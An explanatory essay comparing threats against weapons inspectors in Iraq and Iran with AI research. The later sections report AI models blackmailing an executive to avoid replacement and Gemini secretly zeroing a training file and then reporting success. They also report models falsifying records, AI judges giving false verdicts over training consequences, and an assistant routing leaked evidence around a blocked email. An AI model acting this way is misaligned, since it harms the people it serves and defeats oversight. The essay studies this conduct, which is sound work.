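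The committee published its summary, which is more than 500 pages long, on December 9, 2014. It concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogation methods were ineffective and produced no unique intelligence. The Intercept's *We Tortured Some Folks* (2019) reports that the full study was still secret five years later.

### Staff who may have kept quiet

The CIA's critics and defenders agree that the summary was severe. Greer, a former CIA lawyer, writes in *Examining the Shortcomings of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 'Torture Report'* (2020) that virtually everyone he knew at the agency considered the study biased. He faults Jones and his colleagues for claiming too much and for ignoring what the CIA had done well. If he is right, fear of the agency did not make them cautious in what they wrote.

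But a harsh study could still have left things out. About fifteen staff members worked on the investigation, and any of them might have avoided a search because the CIA would see it, or dropped a passage that seemed likely to cause trouble. Others might have turned down the next investigation of an intelligence agency after seeing what happened to Jones. The published summary would not show any of this, and neither Buckley nor the board examined it, because both had limited their inquiries to the conduct of CIA employees.

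People inside the agency also had reason for caution. VICE News reports that at least one member of the Panetta Review team complained to her supervisors and the inspector general's office that the CIA had publicly credited a detainee with intelligence that came from elsewhere. The agency later suspended the team's work. Officials told VICE News the team was stopped because its findings were damning, while Buckley said the reason was a Justice Department inquiry that began in early 2010. Colleagues who shared the team member's doubts would have seen the work stop after she complained, and may have concluded that complaining was risky.

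## Iraq, Iran and international weapons inspectors

Congress and the CIA worked under the same constitution, and either could take a complaint to the Justice Department. An international weapons inspector has no such authority to turn to in the country where she works, because she is inspecting its government. That government issues her visa, provides her escort and commands the police she would call if someone attacked her. Her principal is a group of other governments, acting through the United Nations Security Council or through the 35-nation board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

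### Immunity and its limits

The IAEA's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1960) gives inspectors "immunity from personal arrest or detention", forbids the host country to seize their baggage, and makes their papers inviolable. Nobody can sue or prosecute them for what they say, write or do on duty, even after they have left the job. This formally protects them from the kind of criminal referral the CIA made against the Senate's staff. The host can't expel agency officials for doing their work. The director general and his spouse and young children have the privileges of diplomats.

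An inspector's immunity belongs to the agency, and only the agency can waive it, so a government gains nothing by pressing her to give it up. A government that thinks an inspector has abused her immunity must first consult the agency, and can then take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. If the government wins, it may withhold the immunity, but not in a way that stops the agency's main work.

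The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors the inviolability "enjoyed by diplomatic agents". Under diplomatic law, this makes them immune from arrest and requires the host to take steps to prevent attacks on them. The host must also do "everything in its power" to ensure their safe conduct to the site and out of the country. Their samples and approved equipment are inviolable too, and they may contact headquarters at any time.

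Colombia protected its judges mainly by hiding their identities, but both treaties require the inspectorate to send inspectors' names to the host government. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a government can reject an inspector without giving a reason. It can't do this for an inspection it has already been notified of, but it can still remove the toughest inspectors from the list for later visits. In September 2023 Iran used a similar right to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced experts on uranium enrichment.

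The larger weakness is enforcement. The state can prosecute a plant owner who threatens a meat inspector, but a government that threatens a weapons inspector would have to prosecute itself. The weapons inspector's safety therefore depends on what other governments will do if that government breaks its promise.

### The Baghdad car park

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, with help from a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM). According to a White House list of Iraqi obstruction, Iraq accepted the inspectors' immunities in May, including their right to enter and leave freely. In June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep the inspectors away from some vehicles.

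The vehicles were carrying equipment for enriching uranium. David Kay, the IAEA's chief inspector on that mission, described the chase in *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000). The agency normally told Iraq at least a day ahead where it wanted to go, and Iraq kept moving the equipment, so Kay turned up at a military base unannounced. Its commander refused to let the team search the base but allowed three inspectors up a water tower, from which they saw the trucks leaving by a back exit. Kay later heard that the commander was shot the next day. Some of Kay's colleagues at the agency complained that he had put their lives in danger, because other countries might now expect them to make surprise inspections too.

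When the shots were fired, Kay telephoned Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, rather than Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA. UNSCOM answered directly to the Security Council, and Kay thought that only the Council or luck could protect a team under fire.

On Monday, September 23, Kay's team of 44 made a surprise search of a building in Baghdad and found records of a nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors for more than 12 hours and took the papers, Stars and Stripes (1991) reported. Officials promised to deliver everything to the team's hotel, but the inspectors found several items missing from the delivery.

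The next day the team went to a second building, loaded its records into their cars and refused to hand them over. Iraq then refused to let the cars leave the car park unless the inspectors left the documents behind. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the papers from the two buildings included a progress report on work on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, and on the device that would start the chain reaction. Payrolls and organisation charts showed a large and well-funded programme.

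Iraq complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by copying employees' personal files, and accused Kay and nearly 30 other American members of working for the CIA. The Council rejected the accusation. Ekeus said the team needed the files to work out how large the programme was and who its key scientists were.

Iraq's suspicion had some basis. Kay said in an interview that he briefed American and British intelligence officers after missions, on Ekeus's instructions, because he wanted better information from them next time. A list of weapons scientists could also endanger the people on it if it reached a hostile government. But Iraq had accepted an obligation to disclose its weapons programmes, and its complaint didn't explain why it had tried to keep the progress report as well.

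The inspectors spent four nights in the car park, sleeping on the documents so that nobody could take them. Television crews filmed the team, and Kay gave CNN a telephone interview, according to Stars and Stripes (1991). The Council's president demanded the team's immediate release with all the documents, according to The Washington Institute. The American government was also threatening to use force again, Kramer (1992) writes.

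Accounts of how the stand-off ended differ in emphasis. According to the UN's chronology, Iraq let the team go after the Council's president threatened enforcement action by its members. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* describes three concessions by Ekeus: the two sides would catalogue the papers together, Iraq would get copies of the videotapes, and the UN would tell Iraq what was in the team's photographs. Ekeus called the concessions modest. Through them Iraq would learn exactly what the inspectors knew, which would help it decide what to go on denying, but the inspectors drove out with the documents at dawn on Saturday.

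Both the threat and the concessions probably mattered. The threat was credible because the same countries had defeated Iraq seven months earlier, and the concessions gave Iraq's leaders a way to back down without appearing to surrender. By holding the team, Iraq had also drawn the world's attention to the papers. On October 14 it acknowledged doing research on nuclear weapons, and a week later it admitted building a site called Al Atheer for that work.

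Blix told Kay that this inspection had been his last, and Kay left the IAEA a few months later without leading another. The interview doesn't give Blix's reasons, but Iraq no longer had to deal with the inspector who had caused it the most trouble. That November a British minister refused to tell Parliament the names of Britain's inspectors, for their personal security (Hansard, 1991), although Iraqi officials had already met many of them.

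The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of UN Inspections* reports that Iraq kept obstructing and threatening inspectors for years. The Council mainly used economic sanctions to pressure Iraq. Kay came to think that the sanctions hurt Iraq's middle class more than Saddam Hussein, and that the Council should have offered to end them on agreed terms and backed the offer with a threat of military action. A principal will struggle to keep protecting its inspectors if it can do so only by hurting bystanders.

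### Threats against the IAEA's director general

In May 2025 the IAEA reported in detail on undeclared nuclear material and activities at four sites in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the findings justified a censure and a referral to the Security Council. On June 12 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack, bombing Iran's enrichment plants.

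Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of giving Israel a pretext and of failing to condemn the attacks. *Kayhan*, a newspaper whose editor is appointed by Iran's supreme leader, called Grossi an Israeli spy and wrote that Iran should put him on trial and execute him if he returned. Ali Larijani, an adviser to the supreme leader, wrote that Iran would settle accounts with Grossi after the war. Britain, France and Germany condemned the threats. Iran's ambassador to the UN denied that his government was threatening Grossi or the inspectors, and said the inspectors were safe.

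The newspaper had no power to try Grossi, and neither statement set out a demand he could meet to make himself safe. Both were closer to calls for retaliation than to blackmail or a bargaining threat. But even a vague warning can frighten the next official who has to sign a critical report. Grossi's diplomatic immunity would have made a trial in Iran illegal, but it could not stop an attacker in Vienna. Austria, where the agency has its headquarters, gave him a police guard that summer. The agency confirmed this but did not say where the danger came from.

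The charge that the agency was biased rests mainly on timing. Iranians could easily connect the board's finding against their country with the Israeli bombing that began a day later. But the timing doesn't show that the agency knew of the attack or wanted it, and Israel must have been preparing it long before the board voted. On the first day of the bombing, Grossi said nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. A few days later he said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a bomb. An Iranian spokesman replied that Grossi had said this too late.

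Iran's other grievance, that its attackers bombed sites it had opened to inspectors, is stronger. Inspection had not protected those sites, and Iranians could reasonably wonder whether it had helped the attackers choose targets. In *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV blames the attacks for a crisis of confidence in international nuclear safeguards.

### How Iran shut the inspectors out

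Iran's parliament voted on June 25, 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA until the country's nuclear sites and scientists were safe. The law didn't threaten inspectors with harm, but it took away their work by barring them from entering without the approval of the Supreme National Security Council. The president put it into effect on July 2, and two days later the inspectors who had stayed in Tehran throughout the war left for Vienna.

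Some inspectors came back in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the attacks had spared. On September 9, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps towards resuming inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun to restore the UN sanctions that an earlier nuclear deal had lifted. When the sanctions returned later that month, Iran said the Cairo agreement no longer applied. It formally ended the agreement in November, after the board demanded information about its uranium. The Washington Times (2025) reported that inspectors had by then gained access to 13 undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones.

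The agency was most worried about a stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. If enriched further, it would be enough for ten bombs, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The agency and Western governments believed that most of it had survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Under its own guidelines, the agency should check such material every month. It also had no access to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material or was operating, Sentinel Colorado reported.

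A second war began on February 28, 2026, a day after that account of the agency's findings appeared, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Iran said the same day it would allow visits only after a final deal. Iran was using access as leverage in the negotiations.

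Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reports that by September Iran was calling routine inspections under continuing attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable". Iran also objected to an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Such an offer gives a government another reason to distrust anyone who sees inside its sites.

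Little had changed by the board's meeting of November 19. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, and that Iran had still not said what had happened to the enriched uranium. Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented a return to the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that this amounted to blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The two sides were partly addressing different concerns, since Grossi's assurance covers rubble and radiation but not the fear that somebody will bomb the sites again once inspectors have confirmed what is there.

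In 1991 the Security Council could threaten Iraq with air strikes and offer to end sanctions. It had less to bargain with in the case of Iran, because sanctions had returned and two countries had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The remaining threat was more bombing, and Iran gives that threat as its reason for keeping inspectors out.

### The threat to leave the treaty

Iran could go further and withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to accept inspections and not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On November 23 the head of parliament's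 national security committee said that parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports.

The threat to expel inspectors has a different target from *Kayhan*'s threat. An inspector whom Iran sends home keeps her salary and is safer than before, so her courage makes no difference. The loss falls on the agency that sent her, which can no longer see what Iran is doing. The same applies when an AI developer can end its evaluators' access.

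Suppose the board values full inspections at 10, inspections of the undamaged sites alone at 4, and no inspections at 0. Iran offers the limited version and threatens to leave if the board insists on more. If the board expects Iran to carry out the threat with probability p, and otherwise to give in, insisting is worth

10 × (1 − p),

which is less than 4 whenever p is above 0.6. Iran's threat doesn't have to be certain to work. A bill that parliament has ready but hasn't passed may raise p at little cost, while an actual withdrawal would use up the threat and could bring another attack.

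The board can still overrate limited inspections. Kay gave the example of Germany between the world wars, where a large force of inspectors went only where the Germans allowed them and created a false sense of security. If limited inspections mainly reassure people who ought to be worried, they may do more harm than good, and the board should refuse them no matter how likely Iran is to leave.

The inspectorate can also lean towards compromise without being threatened. All the IAEA's member countries, including those it inspects, have a say in choosing its director general. Kay thought this made the agency's heads more cautious than its inspectors, who wanted to be tough. An inspected country can also sit on the agency's board, as Iraq almost always did. Kay said that the Security Council therefore gave the job of inspecting Iraq to the director general rather than the board.

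North Korea won concessions by threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its known plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal also put off the inspections for years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

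A threat to leave can also be evidence of guilt, because an innocent country usually has less to gain by shutting inspectors out. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 are hiding a weapons programme. If 16 of those 20 would refuse access, but only 8 of the 80 innocent countries would, then two-thirds of refusals come from guilty countries. If the sites had recently been bombed, and 48 of the innocent countries would refuse out of fear or anger, only 16 of the 64 refusals, or one in four, would come from guilty countries. Iran's enemies gave it an innocent reason to refuse access when they bombed its sites, which made its refusal harder to interpret.

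Inspectors can learn more from a narrow refusal than from a general one. Iraq was willing to let the team leave if it left certain papers behind, which fear of air strikes could not explain. Iran could in principle tell the agency where its enriched uranium is without admitting anyone to a bombed site, so its failure to do so is more suspicious than its refusal to admit inspectors. However, a country that expects another attack might also withhold the location of its most valuable material.

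In 2009 the Security Council tried to make leaving the NPT less rewarding. Resolution 1887 affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, and encouraged exporters of nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand its return. Those conditions might deter a country that depends on foreign reactors and fuel, but they would do little about uranium that Iran enriched itself.

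## AI models that blackmailed the people deciding to replace them

In 2025 Anthropic tested what AI models would do when a company was about to replace them. Most of the time, they threatened the executive in charge. The company, its staff and their emails were fictional. The models worked as AI agents, meaning they had tools, such as an email account, and could take a series of actions with little human input. Unlike Iran, which could bargain with access to its nuclear sites, the models had nothing to withhold, but they had read the executive's secrets in the company's email.

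### The email assistant

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email. The emails show that the company will soon replace Alex with another AI system, and that the chief technology officer responsible is having an extramarital affair. In one email, he begs a colleague to keep quiet about it. In one run, the model noted that it had only seven minutes left, and then blackmailed the officer.

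*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning in a version of the scenario where its main goal is to serve American interests. The model reasoned that it could no longer serve those interests once the company had shut it down. It conceded that using the executive's affair "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because the stakes were high.

In an experiment reported by Fortune (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and some newer models behave very differently. The experiment recorded only whether a model made a threat, and no real executive received one, so the results can't show how often a person would have given in.

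### Is the executive an inspector?

Kyle is only partly like an inspector. He doesn't check whether the model has followed its instructions, and he is replacing it because the company's new leaders have different priorities, not because it broke a rule. He is a decision-maker, like the Colombian mayors whom the FARC threatened. But he has power over the model's future, as an evaluator would if her report could lead a developer to withdraw a model. A model that threatens a manager to keep itself in service might threaten an evaluator for the same reason, though this experiment didn't test that.

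His position meets most of the five conditions for a threat to work. The emails identify him, the affair gives the model leverage, and he has the power to cancel the replacement. He can't easily report the threat, because he would have to show somebody an email about his affair. Credibility is the weak point, because the model can't send anything once the company has wiped it. It would have to expose him before the deadline or arrange for a message to go out later. But the model has little to lose by following through, since the company is going to wipe it anyway.

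### A contrived test

Fortune notes that the set-up left the model only two real options, either to accept its replacement or to attempt blackmail. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the original scenarios highly synthetic and contrived, and object to their artificial urgency. Few real assistants would find proof of an affair, a shutdown order and a deadline in the same inbox. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show how often AI assistants blackmail people in ordinary offices.

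Anthropic also wanted the result to be memorable. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers with that aim have a reason to keep adjusting a scenario until something dramatic happens.

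This is a good reason to distrust the size of the number, but it doesn't fully account for the behaviour. If the scenario forced models into blackmail, all of them would do it. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports a rerun on seven smaller models, in which Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive 28% of the time, Ministral 8B 18% and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 3%. Three models never did. Some small models may have missed the opportunity rather than declined it, but later Claude models, which are capable enough to notice it, have also mostly refused. In the same rerun, adding three lines to the instructions, telling the model to use all available information, including personal information, changed Ministral's rate, so anyone quoting a blackmail rate should say which instructions the model had.

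At least one similar case has also occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, mention the MJ Rathbun incident, in which an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

### Desperation and self-preservation

Some of the models wrote that they wanted to survive, which would explain the blackmail. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements affected what the models did. They ran the blackmail scenario on four openly available models that reason in writing before they act, and collected from each model 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They then removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite everything from that point, 100 times per sentence. If the same idea reappeared later, they removed it again.

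Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them completely barely changed what the model did. Outcomes shifted by between 0.001 and 0.003 in KL divergence, a measure on which zero means no change. Sentences in which the model planned its email to Kyle had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was mostly rationalisation, and that the decision came from spotting the leverage and forming a plan.

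That conclusion applies to what the models wrote, but a model could still have a tendency to preserve itself that affects its choices without appearing in any particular sentence. In a study of emotion concepts, Anthropic researchers looked for influences of this kind inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back to it, and recorded which patterns of internal activity went with each emotion. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, which they call steering.

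The researchers used an early, unreleased version of the model, which blackmailed people in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The "desperate" pattern rose sharply as the model considered how little time it had and decided on blackmail. Strengthening that pattern raised the blackmail rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model produced lines such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, as if the model had lost some of its hesitation.

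A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair. In Schelling's terms, it carried out the punishment without ever making the threat, which left the executive no reason to comply.

Steering is better evidence of a cause than the model's own account of its motives, because the researchers changed one thing and watched the behaviour change. It doesn't show that the model felt desperate, and Anthropic doesn't claim it does. It also doesn't contradict Macar and colleagues, who studied different models. In separate coding tests, steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss this influence.

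### Gaps in safety training

These experiments examined the moments before a threat. Kutasov and colleagues asked why training had left models prone to making threats, and considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct. The model might have picked up bad habits from other training, such as training to complete tasks. Or the safety training might never have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

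They now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The examples did not cover an assistant that runs an inbox and discovers a plan to shut it down. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI character would. It had probably learned how such characters act from science fiction, in which many of them behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that the way people write about AI can become self-fulfilling.

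Two results support the explanation. In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training had been about Claude, so a different name may have made that training seem less relevant. The researchers also trained a model on made-up stories about AIs that behave well, and it misbehaved less in these tests even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

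The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small model further reinforcement learning and found that they behaved better, which they take as a sign that such training hadn't caused the problem. But they used only exercises designed to make the model harmless. These are a reasonable way to test the first explanation, but they are a poor test of the second, which blames training in other skills.

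### Teaching reasons

If the problem was a gap in training, examples of good behaviour might fill it. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of situations like those in the tests, each with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 in which the model behaved properly and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

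They then regenerated the examples with extra instructions telling the model to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 was trained only on the answers, which now discussed why the unethical option was wrong. The rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient method used examples in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, which hardly resembled the tests. In one, a user who protects an electricity grid from hackers asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests that the grid's operators and perhaps its regulators should help decide. Training on 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of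 the earlier kind.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour across three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |

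Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. They may be right, but their experiments also changed the quality of the examples. The most important step in preparing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrewritten answers already contained advice and presumably some reasons, so good judgement seems to have mattered at least as much as including an explanation.

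An experiment on a smaller model gives another reason for caution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the same five rules in three ways: with no explanation, with the explanation that its constitution assigned them, and with reasons based on American interests. The three versions differed little in honesty or alignment. On tests like the blackmail scenario, the first two took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third about as often.

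The reasons given in that experiment were rather strange. The third version was taught that it should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which is unlikely to help a model decide what to do about an affair. The result still suggests that adding a justification to a rule may achieve nothing.

Khursheed and colleagues also found that later training could undo some of the benefit. They rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and all of them learned to do it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the rules argued that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

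### Training close to the test

A model can also score well because it was trained on situations very like the test. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on invented situations that resembled the blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

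Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, and Anthropic has applied its broader methods to every model it has released since. Opus 4.5's score is more informative than Sonnet 4.5's 0%, but it isn't entirely independent of the test. Anthropic chose the methods partly because they worked on the blackmail scenario, and because the company published the scenario in 2025, newer models' pretraining data may include descriptions of it.

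New scenarios from other researchers avoid most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues wrote 35, set in seven industries including finance, health care and law. In each, the model comes across some pressure, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity to do something improper about it. Neither is spelled out, and there is no artificial deadline. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on ten models, and then repeated the tests with the pressure, the opportunity or both removed. These are the results for eight of the ten:

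| Model | Pressure and opportunity | Pressure only | Opportunity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 14.1% | 35.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

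The percentages cover deception, sabotage and other misconduct as well as coercion, so they can't be compared directly with the 96% blackmail rate from 2025. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with a human expert's on a sample of 105. With neither pressure nor opportunity, each model misbehaved in at most 1.3% of runs.

The results for the two Claude models fit the account in *Teaching Claude Why*. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar situations, did worse on these new ones than Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't. But Sonnet 4.6 was also newer, and the rate for OpenAI's models fell by two-thirds between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so general progress may explain part of the difference. The results for Google's models show that the problem isn't confined to models from 2025.

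The last two columns matter most for protecting an inspector. Removing the opportunity cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate by about three-quarters, while removing the pressure cut it by about a third. A company usually can't promise never to replace a model, but it can prevent the model from reading its managers' private correspondence.

### Other failures in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues searched for new kinds of misconduct in models from six developers. They invented workplaces, had an AI auditor play the human staff, and kept adjusting the scenarios until a model misbehaved. They then ran the final scenarios 20 times on each model. Because they had searched for failures, and had worked more with some models than others, the rates are not a fair way to rank the models. No misconduct in 20 runs is also weak evidence, since the true rate could still be up to 16% by the study's method of calculating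 uncertainty.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a project to remove another model's ability to introspect. It has objected twice on that model's behalf, and the project's leader has told it the decision is final. In the run Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros, so the training ran normally but had no effect, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly whether anything was missing from its report. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes blocked the work openly without permission.

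In another scenario, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and wants the records altered to hide it. DeepSeek V4 altered them in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Sonnet 4.6 in none. In a related scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. A model that helps a user do wrong is a more ordinary danger than one that resists being replaced. A person who wants to threaten an inspector may soon find it easy to have an AI agent search for something to use against the inspector.

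### Judges that changed their findings

The study's experiment most relevant to inspection put AI models in the role of inspector. Developers increasingly use AI models to judge the behaviour of other models, and act on the verdicts. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would have helped a government watch its citizens. Each judge had only to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers told the judge that its developer would use every "no" to train future models not to refuse.

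Many of the judges gave false verdicts, though nobody had threatened them. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 85.6% of its 90 attempts, Sonnet 4.6 in 82.2% and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a false verdict would count against refusals, Opus 4.8's rate fell to 3.3% and Mythos Preview's to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same each time, so the judges must have been responding to the consequences of their verdicts, as they often wrote in their reasoning.

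Judges from other developers mostly gave correct answers. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. This doesn't prove they are more reliable, because the researchers had selected refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. The experiment does show that good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another, since Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in almost none of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios but gave false findings here four times out of five.

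Protecting a judge like this from threats would not make it accurate, because the pressure comes from its own view of what the principal will do. The principal could avoid saying how it will use the findings, which helped Mythos Preview, but the model still gave the wrong answer 27.8% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance reduced its false verdicts to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a verdict.

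### A legitimate way to object

The original blackmail scenario gave the model no good way to contest its replacement. A model that used blackmail only because it saw no alternative might behave well if it could ask a second manager to review the decision. A company could provide such a review cheaply.

Lynch and colleagues tested something close to this by giving their judges a third answer, declining to give a verdict. Under the original definition of compliance, false verdicts fell from 85.6% to 4.4% for Mythos Preview, from 74.4% to 16.7% for Opus 4.8, and from 82.2% to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Many of the false verdicts had evidently come from judges that would decline when given the option. But none of the Claude judges gave the correct verdict either, so the principal would have known only that they objected. A lack of options doesn't easily explain the remaining false verdicts, since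 those judges could have declined.

Declining a task is also different from challenging a decision. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini had already challenged the decision, and it began acting in secret after the people in charge overruled its objections.

In a fourth, more complicated scenario, Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, finds evidence that the company is about to exaggerate a model's safety. It raises this with the company's leaders, who reject its concerns, and at first it accepts their answer. Then the employee responsible resigns, the evidence disappears, and the assistant tries to email outside auditors. When the system blocks the message, the assistant gives the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helps her word an innocent-looking question to researchers at other companies. The models seldom leaked confidential information themselves.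 Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and six never did.

These scenarios don't compare a model that can appeal with one that can't, so they don't show how much blackmail an appeal process would prevent. They do suggest that the value of an appeal process depends on what the model does when it loses. In a more encouraging transcript from *Teaching Claude Why*, a model trained on ethical advice was put in Kyle's scenario and considered complaining to management about the rushed timetable. It concluded that the chief executive had already approved the plan, and accepted its own shutdown.

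### Evaluation awareness

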